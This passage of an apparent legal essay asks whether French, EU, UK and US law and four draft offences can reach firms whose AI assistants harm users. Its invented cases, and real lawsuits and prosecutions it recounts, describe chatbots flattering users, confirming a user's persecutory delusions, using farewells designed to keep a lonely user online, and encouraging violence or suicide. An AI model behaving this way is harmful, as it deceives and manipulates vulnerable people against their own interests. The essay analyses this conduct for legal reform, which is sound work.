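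Karl's illness would satisfy the requirement of serious harm. A prosecutor could argue that ten weeks of nightly agreement had altered his judgement, but it is a stretch to say that an assistant that gave way whenever he objected held him in subjection. Intent is a bigger obstacle. French law requires it for offences of this class unless a statute provides otherwise, and knowingly accepting a risk does not normally count as intent. The managers knew that the update fed suspicions, but they probably did not know that they were keeping anyone in subjection.

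Ines's company chose its technique deliberately and repeated it every night, but there is little evidence of subjection or serious harm. The older offence of abuse of weakness doesn't list loneliness among the weaknesses it covers. Joan's hearing loss might be on that list, but it did not make her easier to mislead in writing, and overpaying by £2,100 is probably not serious enough.

The 2024 law also created a much more precise offence of using pressure or repeated manoeuvres to urge a sick person to give up medical treatment, when giving it up is clearly likely to have very serious consequences. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or three if the patient follows the advice. An assistant that kept telling a patient to stop taking antipsychotic drugs would match the conduct described, but the prosecutor would still need a person who could be found guilty. Karl's assistant, by contrast,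 only stopped talking about seeing a doctor.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulative AI since February 2025. Point (a) applies to systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Point (b) applies to systems that distort behaviour by exploiting a vulnerability on the Act's closed list, which does not include loneliness. It also requires actual or likely significant harm.

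National authorities can fine the company that supplies or uses the system up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act is not criminal law and nobody can be imprisoned under it.

In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that interpret the ban broadly, though they do not bind the courts. The Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, for example by exploiting weaknesses in the human ratings used to train it. The Commission counts psychological and financial harm, and treats the victim's vulnerability and the build-up of harm over time as relevant. The ban does not cover ordinary lawful persuasion.

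Under the ban, a regulator would not have to prove what any manager was thinking or that Karl would otherwise have stayed well, which are the two hardest things to prove in his case. It could use a large sample of conversations to show that the update distorted users' behaviour and was likely to harm some of them badly. The developer's best defence would be that it did not act "purposefully", since it never set out to manipulate anyone. A court might give that word more weight than the guidelines do.

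Krook accepts that the Act covers significant harm that accumulates over time, but doubts it will prevent harm from prolonged conversations with chatbots. Each exchange may seem insignificant, while months of them deepen a user's despair. The Act requires that people be told they are talking to a machine, but this offers little protection because people become attached to chatbots they know are artificial. Krook also cites evidence that such disclosures can increase users' trust.

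The objection is partly about detection, since the Act does not require the harm to come from one conversation and a regulator can examine months of records. But point (a) also requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have made, which fits a purchase better than a slowly growing delusion. In Karl's case, the regulator would probably have to rely on his decision to confront the neighbour. In Ines's case, it would have to add up hundreds of small decisions to stay online, none of which did her significant harm by itself.

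The EU amended the Act in 2026 without changing this. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amending regulation adds two bans to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026. The bans cover apps that make fake nude images and systems that produce child sexual abuse material (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps and AI systems*).

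### The British chatbot offences that never became law

In April 2026, the UK Parliament dropped a proposed criminal offence of supplying a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content. The law firm Wiggin nevertheless describes the Crime and Policing Act 2026 as creating this offence, as does Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. A third firm's note, RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), treated the offence in June as a proposal still before Parliament.

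Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, proposed a set of chatbot offences, which the Lords added to the bill in March. They were among 532 Lords amendments, 27 of which the government opposed (House of Commons Library, 2026). The Commons rejected Kidron's offences. On 16 April the Lords voted by 121 to 115 not to insist on them (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026).

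The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful internet content, to AI services. This power is already in force, but it imposes no duties on chatbot companies until ministers make regulations. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they put draft regulations before Parliament first. The power covers only illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit or assist certain serious offences. Manipulating an adult is not a crime in itself, so the regulations could not cover it unless it also involved a criminal offence.

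The rejected text, in UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions and Amendments*, would have gone further by making it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to create or supply a chatbot that produced illegal content for anyone or harmful content for under-18s. Harmful content included content presented "with the intent or effect of detrimentally or coercively extending the user's engagement". That fairly describes the companion app's farewell, but this part of the offence would not have covered Ines, who is 26.

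Failing to assess the risks of a chatbot that produced such content was also to be an offence. The assessment had to cover sycophancy and emotional manipulation for companion chatbots, which the text defined widely enough to include any assistant people use for emotional connection. Most popular assistants would eventually show prohibited content to somebody. The developer of Karl's assistant never tested how the update treated people who believed they were being persecuted, so it might have been guilty even if the update had nothing to do with his illness.

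The prosecutor did not have to prove intent or recklessness. The accused could escape conviction by proving that they had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users a way to report bad content. One poorly drafted clause required companies to ensure that a companion used language suggesting that its relationship with the user should exclude others, which must be the opposite of what Kidron meant.

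In the Lords' *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (Hansard, 2026), Lord Davies of Gower asked whether the engineer, the employee who pressed the "publish" button, the senior managers, the investors or the chief executive would go to prison. The text partly settled this by making directors and managers liable if they consented to or connived at the company's offence. But it also made it a crime to "create" a chatbot of the kind it covered, so a junior engineer might also be liable.

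The minister Sarah Jones told the Commons that regulation was "more effective and proportionate" than criminal law and could reach companies abroad (Hansard). Kidron replied that the planned regulations offered neither enforcement nor redress and left parents and children with nowhere to seek help (Hansard). She had also complained that the police could find no perpetrator to pursue, because a chatbot is not a person (Hansard). Jones's reasons apply well to product testing, which a regulator can inspect before anyone is hurt. Kidron was right that the government's power is too narrow, but the offences she proposed would also have done little for adults whom a chatbot harmed with lawful words.

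English law has one offence that punishes psychological domination without requiring a diagnosis. Since 2015 it has been a crime to control or coerce a partner or relative repeatedly, if this causes serious distress that substantially disrupts the victim's daily life and the accused knew or ought to have known that it would. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Neither a companion app nor its maker counts as a partner or relative, so Ines could not rely on this law even if her distress were much worse. But the offence shows that Parliament can define serious mental harm by its effect on daily life, at least when the law covers only narrowly defined relationships.

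### The Tennessee felony that became a study

Many web pages wrongly report that Tennessee has made it a felony to train AI to offer emotional support. LegiList's *SB 1493* (2026) shows how easily this mistake could arise. It lists the bill as "enacted" and begins its summary with the felony, but the amendments described further down the page removed the felony from the bill.

As introduced in December 2025, the Tennessee bill would have made it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to do any of several things, including encouraging suicide, providing emotional support through open-ended conversations, acting as a companion, and encouraging people to isolate themselves from family and friends. Second-degree murder is in the same felony class in Tennessee. Victims could also have sued for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus punitive damages.

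On 23 April 2026 the state Senate replaced all this with an advisory council on AI. The House then replaced the council with a study by TACIR, a state research commission, which must report by 31 January 2027. The Senate agreed the same day, and the bill became law in that form in May.

The original felony would have fit the companion case poorly. It would have covered Ines's company for training a companion at all, including the parts she valued, but not for adopting the farewell reply, because the company added that to the model's instructions without new training. The bill also did not require anyone to have been harmed, so a developer could have faced decades in prison for a chatbot that comforted widowers and did them no harm.

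### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, after prosecutors read the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". The investigation does not concern the manipulation of a user.

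ChatGPT is not a person, so the prosecutors need to find a person to hold responsible. Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as equally responsible for it, but a helper must normally intend the crime to happen. The subpoena asked OpenAI for its policies on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, its organisational charts for three dates including the day of the shooting, and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. These records could show who was responsible for what, but it seems very unlikely that any of those people intended a shooting.

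A British court dealt with similar events in 2023. As Krook recounts, a chatbot had assured Jaswant Singh Chail that he was not mad to be an "assassin" and would succeed in killing the Queen. Prosecutors charged Chail, not the company behind the chatbot.

In September Uthmeier proposed a law that would impose criminal penalties on corporations when their chatbots "engage in crimes", according to *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026). The law might remove the need to find a guilty employee, but it would not make manipulation criminal, because it depends on other laws to define the crimes. The legislature would also have to decide what it means for software to commit a crime that requires intent.

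Rohrer reported on 8 September that the investigation was still under way (2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). Uthmeier also opened a civil case on 1 June (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). On 28 September he asked the court in that case to stop OpenAI temporarily from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The request was filed in Highlands County (WLRN, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*). Such an order would not require a criminal conviction.

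The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, came closer to a workable standard of fault. It originally provided for fines of up to $100,000 for anyone who offered a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it drew minors into sexual conduct or encouraged suicide, self-harm or imminent violence. The recklessness standard would fit the conduct of Karl's managers after the fourth week, but the bill's list of harms did not include delusions or dependence.

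### Lawsuits over deaths and delusions

Private lawsuits come closer to Karl's case. Two of the best known followed the deaths of the American teenagers Sewell Setzer, who had used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT. According to Lord Clement-Jones, speaking in the Lords in March, the families argue that deceptively designed chatbots without adequate safeguards are defective products (Hansard).

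In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims by Setzer's mother proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed that November, three of them from people who said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions.

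Karl would have a reasonable claim of this kind. He would only have to show that the update more likely than not caused his illness, without having to find a guilty manager. New EU product liability rules will make such claims easier. Member states must apply them to products released after 9 December 2026. The rules cover software and compensate people for medically recognised damage to their psychological health. Courts must also presume causation in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that causation is likely. Ines has no medically recognised injury, so these rules would do little for her.

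Bublitz and Merkel's complaint that compensation deters too little is weaker in the United States, where juries can add punitive damages.

### Fraud and consumer law for Joan

Existing consumer law can deal with Joan's case without a new crime or a theory of mental control. Under Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a trader may not leave out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change their decision. This almost certainly includes the fact that the £1,100 aid works just as well for mild hearing loss. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine the retailer up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and make it compensate customers. Joan's own position is weaker, because consumers' special rights to refunds for unfair practices do not cover mere omissions.

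If the managers were dishonest, a prosecutor could also consider fraud, which carries up to ten years in prison. Under English law, a misleading statement counts as false, even when every word is true, if the speaker knows it is or might be misleading. The assistant arguably implied that the premium aid would serve Joan better than the others. The prosecutor would have to show that the managers knew customers would understand the assistant that way, but not that Joan's capacity to reason was affected.

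Consumer law may help Ines. Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance on unfair commercial practices, the law protects a consumer's decision to keep using a service, such as by scrolling further through a feed. A regulator could argue that the farewell reply unfairly influenced such decisions, without having to prove that it harmed her health.

The largest gap in the criminal law is therefore in Karl's case. Regulators may be able to fine his developer, and he may win damages, but no offence clearly applies to managers who know that their product is reinforcing delusions and keep it running. Adults such as Ines have little protection under criminal law, but this matters less while it is unclear how much the farewell replies harmed them. The table assumes that each law applies where the user lives and that the rejected proposals had passed.

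| Law or proposal | Status and heaviest penalty | Joan | Karl | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French subjection offence | In force; seven years, €1 million | No | Unlikely, for lack of intent | Unlikely, for lack of subjection and serious harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | In force; €35 million or 7% of turnover | Unlikely, because her loss is small | Possibly | Only if the harm is significant |
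| Kidron's chatbot offences | Rejected in April 2026; five years | No | Possibly, for poor risk assessment | Unlikely, because she is an adult |
| Tennessee felony | Replaced by a study; would have been a Class A felony | Unlikely | Possibly, if the developer trained the model for emotional support | Yes, for the companion itself |
| Florida's aiding theory | Under investigation in September 2026 | No | No | No |
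| Consumer law | In force; 10% of turnover in Britain | Yes | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Fraud | In force; ten years in England | Possibly, if the managers were dishonest | No | Unlikely |
| Product liability and negligence | In force; compensation | Unlikely, because she has no injury | Yes, if he can prove causation | Unlikely without a recognised injury |

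## Drafting a narrower offence

A legislature could fill the gap in Karl's case with a much narrower offence than Bublitz and Merkel's. Any draft would have to be clear enough for people to know what it forbids, allow ordinary persuasion and respect adults' own choices. Italy once had an offence that met none of these requirements.

### Italy's crime of subjugating a mind

Italy's 1930 penal code, adopted under Mussolini, created a crime called *plagio*. Since Roman times the word had referred to stealing or enslaving people. The code applied it to anyone who brought another person into "total" subjection to his power, and set a sentence of 5 to 15 years. According to the Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 96/1981* (1981), most of the parliamentary commission that reviewed the code objected that the offence was too vague, but the justice minister kept it.

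For almost forty years, every trial for *plagio* ended in acquittal. Then in 1968 a Rome court convicted Aldo Braibanti, a gay Marxist philosopher who had fought in the Resistance. The father of one of two young men who had lived with him had complained to prosecutors. According to *Brainwashing, Italian-Style*, by FOB, a group that campaigns for religious freedom, the prosecutors claimed that Braibanti had worn the men down with hunger, lack of sleep and isolation to make them his lovers.

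The complainant's son, Giovanni Sanfratello, was an adult. His family had him seized and held for 15 months in a psychiatric hospital, where doctors gave him electric and insulin shocks. He still told the court that Braibanti had not subjugated him. The other man, Piercarlo Toscani, accused Braibanti of having "entered his mind" (FOB's *In memory of Aldo Braibanti*). The court sentenced Braibanti to nine years. An appeal court reduced this to four, and he served about two.

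Bitter Winter's *Brainwashing, Italian-Style* quotes the argument that several methods, each too weak to work alone, could together subjugate a person. This is not absurd, and Karl's prosecutor would make a similar argument about ten weeks of flattering replies. But the Italian statute specified no methods, so a court could count anything it disliked about a defendant's ideas and way of life as part of the combination.

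In 1978 a Rome judge investigating a priest, Emilio Grasso, for the same crime asked the Constitutional Court whether the offence was valid. The court annulled it in 1981. It held that a criminal law must use intelligible words and describe something that courts can verify with the knowledge of the time. Nobody had established that one person could totally subjugate another by psychological means alone, or how a court would recognise it.

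The judges considered whether a court could at least separate persuasion, which leaves people able to refuse, from suggestion, which supposedly does not. They observed that everyone is suggestible to some degree, and that nobody could measure the point at which influence prevented a free choice or tell how far the victim had already been inclined to agree. A court could therefore judge only by the outcome, and would tend to convict when the victim held unconventional beliefs afterwards. Love, religion, teaching and medicine can all create intense dependence, so the judges agreed with critics who had called the offence a "drifting mine", in the English translation hosted by CESNUR, a research centre on new religions.

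Lawyers for Grasso's accusers had proposed a narrower test, under which the accused must have cut the victim off from other people and the victim must feel deprived once the relationship ended. The judges rejected this too, because people in any close relationship come to need each other, and only a subjective judgement about the pain of parting could show that the need had gone too far. A prosecutor in Ines's case would want to use this test, since Ines has dropped her friends and would hate to lose her companion.

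A court today could answer some of these objections, because a company can measure how strongly a feature influences randomly chosen groups of users, and chat logs record what a user believed at the start. But no log can prove that a user has lost their freedom of mind. A safer draft would rely on facts that prosecutors can prove with witnesses and documents, such as which feature the company used, what warnings it received and whether users became ill.

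### The cost to other minds

A law that protects Karl's mind also restricts what other people may do with theirs. Crutchfield's *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying* illustrates the problem with the example of a neighbour who likes to cook with the windows open. The smell drifts next door, and tiny particles settle on the furniture. If property rights forbade every such intrusion, the neighbour could not use his own kitchen as he liked. Philosophers call this hog-tying, because a right that is too strong restricts the people it is supposed to free.

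People intrude on one another's minds even more than neighbours intrude on one another. A picture framer changes how viewers see the colours in a painting. The wording of a choice can lead people to reject a public health measure they would otherwise support. Novelists put thoughts into readers' heads, and roadside advertisers do the same to passers-by without their consent. Crutchfield looks for a line between these influences and sinister ones. He considers four tests: whether an influence bypasses reason, relies on trickery or pressure, is intentional, or has a large effect. He argues that each test would either rule out something harmless or allow something sinister. He concludes that people have only a weak right against influence, and that rights over the body and ordinary privacy can deal with the worst cases.

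This is a serious objection to a broad right, but crimes seldom depend on a single test. Theft, for example, requires a person to take someone else's property, act dishonestly and intend to keep it. An offence that combines several conditions can likewise exclude the picture framer, who influences people intentionally but does not know that his frames are making anyone ill. Crutchfield's objection is stronger against an offence with fewer conditions.

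### What American and European law allows

In the United States, the First Amendment protects most persuasion and even many lies. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. The amendment does not protect fraud, true threats, misleading advertisements or speech that is an integral part of a crime. Michelle Carter's free-speech defence failed in Massachusetts because of that last exception.

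William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to hang themselves. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court held that the state could punish him for assisting a suicide, but not merely for encouraging or advising one. If encouraging a suicide can be protected speech, agreeing with a man about a van in his street probably can be too. A crime of "confirming a user's delusions" would therefore be vulnerable to challenge in American courts, because it would punish speech for the opinion it expresses.

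The Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that even a prosecutor who charges someone with making threats must prove at least recklessness, because people would otherwise censor themselves for fear of a mistake. An offence based on what an assistant wrote would probably need the same minimum level of fault.

American law on product design is less settled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choice of which posts to show as protected expression, but left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A company that chooses its AI companion's farewell because it keeps people talking is hardly expressing an opinion, but the farewell still consists of words, and a court might protect them.

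European law gives legislatures more room to restrict speech. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may do so if the restriction has a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. The Convention protects advertising less than political speech. The EU's Digital Services Act also forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users.

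Greece had made it a crime to intrude on people's religious beliefs by improper means, including taking advantage of their inexperience, trust or need. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights found that a Jehovah's Witness's conviction had violated his freedom of religion, because the Greek courts had not shown that he used improper means. In *Larissis v. Greece* (1998), it accepted air force officers' convictions for pressing their religion on subordinates, who could not easily walk away from a superior, but not their convictions for pressing it on civilians. The Convention therefore allows convictions for exploiting a weakness, but the prosecutor has to prove what the accused did wrong, and a change in the listener's beliefs isn't enough.

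### What a user can agree to

The Italian minister who introduced *plagio* thought a victim's consent was irrelevant, because nobody could give away their own liberty. The Spanish legal scholar Bardavío Antón, in *Coercive Persuasion As a Specific Type of Violence in Criminal Law*, reaches a similar conclusion about cults. He regards coercive persuasion as violence that works gradually and without the victim noticing. He therefore considers the victim's agreement invalid, even if she feels better for it, since society "does not want to have happy slaves". He would require neither a mental injury nor a vulnerable victim.

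Bardavío Antón is right that people can agree to things because someone has worn them down. He would have the statute list the forbidden techniques, including control of a victim's emotions, surroundings and information. That would give courts more guidance than *plagio* did, but the list also describes a strict boarding school. Sanfratello's case also shows the danger of dismissing consent too easily, because his family and the court explained away his statement that he had chosen his own life.

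Adults should be able to consent to flattery. A man who asks a chatbot to praise his poems, knowing it would praise anything, has no grounds for complaint when it does. People may also accept some emotional dependence, as they do when they fall in love or join a religious order. English law generally lets adults consent to minor injuries, but it requires a good reason for serious ones, such as surgery or sport. A similar rule would suit mental harm, and therapy would count as a good reason.

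Consent also has to cover the influence that caused the harm. Karl agreed to use an assistant, but he didn't agree to be flattered by it. Ines may have accepted that she would grow attached to her companion, but not that the company would choose the companion's farewells to keep her online.

Dependence is a further problem because it weakens a person's ability to withdraw consent. Suppose a user sets a one-hour limit in the afternoon and overrides it every night at midnight. The company can cite the override as consent, but the limit is better evidence of what she wants when she thinks about it. Her consent to longer sessions should stop counting once the company knows that she keeps trying to leave and failing. If she has never tried to leave, a court should hesitate to decide that she would be better off without the app.

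### Four drafts and six cases

In the drafts below, "serious mental harm" means a recognised mental illness, or a lasting loss of control over one's thoughts or behaviour that seriously disrupts daily life.

1. **Exploitation.** A person is guilty if they know that someone, or a group of people, has a mental weakness and intentionally use it for gain without informed consent. They must thereby cause serious mental harm and have known that they were taking an unjustified risk of it.
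2. **Continuing after notice.** A provider of a product or service is guilty if it learns that a feature is causing users serious mental harm and keeps the feature in use without taking reasonable steps to stop the harm.
3. **Failure to prevent.** A provider is guilty if its product or service causes a user serious mental harm, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such harm.
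4. **Endangerment.** A provider is guilty if it knowingly exposes users to a serious and unjustified risk of serious mental harm, whether or not anyone is harmed.

None of these drafts mentions AI. Applying them to other people who influence minds, in three more invented cases, helps show whether the wording separates wrongdoing from ordinary life.

A therapist treats a lonely man who comes to depend on his weekly sessions. She charges for each one and expects the treatment to make him feel worse before he gets better. A novelist publishes a book whose hero kills himself, and several depressed readers write to say it has made them much worse. An advertiser shows truthful advertisements for slimming products to women whose browsing suggests they hate their bodies, and some of the women develop eating disorders.

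| Draft | Joan's retailer | Karl's developer | Ines's company | Therapist | Novelist and publisher | Advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | No | No, because probably nobody used his condition for gain | No, because her harm is not serious enough | No, because the patient agreed to real treatment | No | Yes, if it foresaw the risk and the advertisements caused a disorder |
| Continuing after notice | No | Only if managers had learned that the update was making users ill | No | No | Possibly, if they keep selling the book unchanged | Yes, once it learns of the harm |
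| Failure to prevent | No | Not while causation is in doubt | No | Possibly, if the patient becomes seriously ill | Possibly, because publishers seldom have such procedures | Probably, if the advertisements caused a disorder |
| Endangerment | No | Probably, for the weeks after the complaints | Only with evidence of a serious risk | No, because the risk is justified | Possibly, if a jury thinks the book does not justify the risk | Probably, if it knew of the risk |

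None of the drafts would criminalise what Joan's retailer did, because Joan suffered no serious mental harm and was never at much risk of it. That is the right result, since consumer law already covers it.

### Exploiting a known weakness

The exploitation draft is the closest to Bublitz and Merkel's proposal and the easiest to defend in principle. It would cover a fraudster who builds a chatbot imitating a widow's dead husband, sells her messages supposedly from him, and sees that she is becoming ill. It would also cover the advertiser, and rightly so, because the law can fairly treat deliberately seeking out women who hate their bodies as exploitation.

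Few innocent people would be at risk. The most troubling case is a medium who believes in her own powers and charges grieving clients for sessions. She knows they are grieving and gains from it. If she also knew that a client was getting worse, a jury that thought her beliefs ridiculous might convict her where it would acquit a priest. The *plagio* judges warned of this kind of prejudice, though under the narrower offence the prosecutor must at least prove a serious injury.

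This caution means the prosecutor still has to prove almost everything that made the original offence so hard to apply: the weakness, the accused's knowledge of it, an intention to use it and a causal link to one person's illness. None of the three AI companies would be guilty of the narrower offence.

A company could also avoid the offence if it stopped asking users whether they are lonely and let automated tests find which replies work, because no employee would then know which users those replies worked on. The draft would cover deliberate predators but miss most of the harm that comes from optimisation.

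### Carrying on after learning of the harm

Product safety law already punishes some people for what they do after they discover a danger. American companies must promptly tell a federal regulator about seriously dangerous products. In 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted two executives who knew that Gree dehumidifiers could catch fire and failed to report the danger. They were convicted even though they had not set out to sell a dangerous machine.

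An offence of continuing after notice would apply the same idea to a feature that harms minds. The prosecutor would have to prove that the feature was causing serious mental harm to users in general, but not that it caused Karl's illness. A large experiment might prove the general harm even when nobody could be sure about any one user. The draft also removes a timing problem in Karl's case, where the managers' fault is clearest after much of the damage may already have happened.

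But the managers might not be convicted under it. The 40 complaints did not show that the assistant was making anyone ill, and the managers were still reviewing the matter. They could truthfully say that they had not *learned* of serious harm. Ines's company has an even easier defence, because it postponed the study that might have revealed such harm.

A company could exploit this wording by never closing a review or finalising its conclusions. It could also withdraw a feature after complaints and bring back a very similar one under another name. A legislature could reduce both problems by setting a deadline for investigating credible reports and defining a feature by its function.

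The novelist's publisher is the innocent party most at risk. Leipzig banned Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero shoots himself, in 1775 because the novel was said to inspire imitators. Under this draft, a modern publisher who received enough letters from distressed readers might have to add warnings or stop selling the book.

The best answer is to limit the offence to interactive products that the provider can change after release. The developer of an assistant can change how it responds to people in crisis without changing it for other users, whereas a publisher cannot rewrite a novel for one depressed reader alone. The developer can also see how people use the product, without having to wait for letters as a publisher does. These differences give the limit a practical basis beyond AI being new.

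### Failing to prevent the harm

British law has several offences that punish a company for failing to prevent someone else's crime. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if a person acting for it pays a bribe to help its business, unless the company proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Parliament later created similar offences for tax evasion and fraud. The fraud offence took effect in September 2025 and applies only to large organisations. The penalty is a fine, and the prosecutor does not have to show that any director knew about the crime.

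This approach is attractive for AI because there may be no single employee who knows enough to be guilty. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, points out that a related rule in Italian law can hold a company liable even when nobody has identified the individual offender, and thinks this could matter for AI systems, where many people share the work.

However, the British offences all depend on a human being committing a crime, and there may be no such crime when an assistant harms a user. The draft therefore has to use the harm itself in place of the crime, which makes it far wider than the British offences. For example, a clinic would have to defend its procedures whenever treatment made a patient seriously ill, and a publisher would have to prove that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent its novels from making readers depressed.

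American courts would probably reject outright an offence with no knowledge requirement. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents. The justices feared that booksellers would sell only what they had inspected. A developer facing a similar rule would probably make its assistant refuse to discuss grief, religion or suspicion.

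The draft also does little to help Karl, because the prosecutor must still prove that the assistant caused his illness. If she could, the developer would find it hard to defend itself, because it lacked tests and responded slowly to complaints.

Companies could try to satisfy the defence with paperwork, though juries do not always accept this. In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, even though it had reported its own bribes and argued that such a small firm did not need elaborate rules. But when a technology is new, the companies largely set the standard by which a jury would judge them. In April 2025, for example, a developer that did not test for sycophancy before release could have said that OpenAI didn't either.

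Campaigners have nevertheless supported this kind of law. MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026) reported that 31 organisations and individuals had backed Baroness Kidron's amendment. Her proposed offences, which were rejected, contained a reasonable-steps defence. Her text at least tied liability to specified kinds of content or to missing risk assessments, which this draft does not do.

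### Exposing users to a serious risk

Like the law on drunk driving, the endangerment draft does not require anyone to be hurt. Many American states already punish people who recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury by any means. Yvonne McDermott Rees, a law professor at Queen's University Belfast, makes a similar proposal for chatbots in Live Science's *AI chatbots are turbocharging violence against women and girls*. She suggests punishing people who release a chatbot that can easily be used to abuse women and who have not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, and compares this with reckless driving and keeping a dangerous dog.

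British safety law shows how such an offence works when the danger comes from an organisation. Employers must protect the public from risks to health or safety as far as is reasonably practicable. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum, whose cooling system had contained the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. The prosecution did not have to prove that any bacteria had escaped into the street.

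Italy has written an endangerment offence specifically for AI. In August 2026, its government gave final approval to a decree that would punish people who design, train, produce, sell or professionally use a high-risk AI system without suitable safety measures or human oversight, if this creates a concrete danger. Rinaldini reports that endangering someone's life or personal safety would carry a sentence of one to five years, reduced for gross negligence, and that companies would face fines and other penalties. The official gazette had not yet published the decree when she wrote in September.

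The Italian offence would rarely apply to companions or ordinary assistants, because it covers only systems that are high-risk under the EU's AI Act, such as software that screens job applicants. The offence also requires a concrete danger, so a missing safety measure is not a crime by itself. A suicidal user's life might be in danger, but a lonely user who stays up too late would probably not meet this requirement. Rinaldini approves of these limits, but worries that judges could interpret gross negligence so broadly that companies would be liable for almost any technical error.

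Under the endangerment draft, Karl's prosecutor would no longer have to prove what would have happened to him on the old version. She could replay conversations with deluded users on both versions, and ask psychiatrists how dangerous it is to keep confirming such beliefs. The complaints would help show when the managers learned of the risk, and they would have to justify their delay from that point on.

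The case against Ines's company would remain weak. Prosecutors can prove an endangerment offence without showing that anyone was harmed, but they need good evidence of danger, and nobody has shown that the farewell created a serious risk of illness or loss of control.

The word "unjustified" protects the therapist, whose treatment is worth its risks, much better than it protects the novelist. A jury would have to decide whether his book was good enough to justify upsetting vulnerable readers. No court should have to make that judgment, which is another reason to limit the offence to interactive products.

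Even with that limit, the draft offence could do harm. A cautious developer might have its assistant end the conversation whenever a user seemed disturbed, leaving some people with nobody to talk to late at night. Developers might also stop testing to avoid learning of any danger. Punishing gross negligence would remove the incentive not to test, but would also expose honest developers to prosecution while experts still disagree about which designs are safe.

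The most promising offence would combine the warning required by the second draft with the risk required by the fourth. It could make a provider of an interactive assistant guilty if a senior manager receives credible evidence that a feature is exposing users to a serious risk of serious mental harm, recognises the risk, and keeps the feature in use without good reason. Regulators could separately require companies to test their products and pass serious reports to a named manager, to discourage them from ignoring complaints.

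Karl's managers would have a case to answer for the weeks after the complaints if the prosecutor could prove that they recognised the danger. Ines's company would have one only if better evidence of danger reached its senior managers and they carried on regardless. The offence would not cover the therapist, the novelist or Karl's brother. It would not cover the advertiser either, so existing consumer law would have to deal with the advertisements unless they caused an illness that the exploitation draft could cover. An American court might still decide that an assistant's replies are protected speech, but the prosecution could reasonably answer that the crime was keeping a known danger in use, whatever opinion the assistant expressed.
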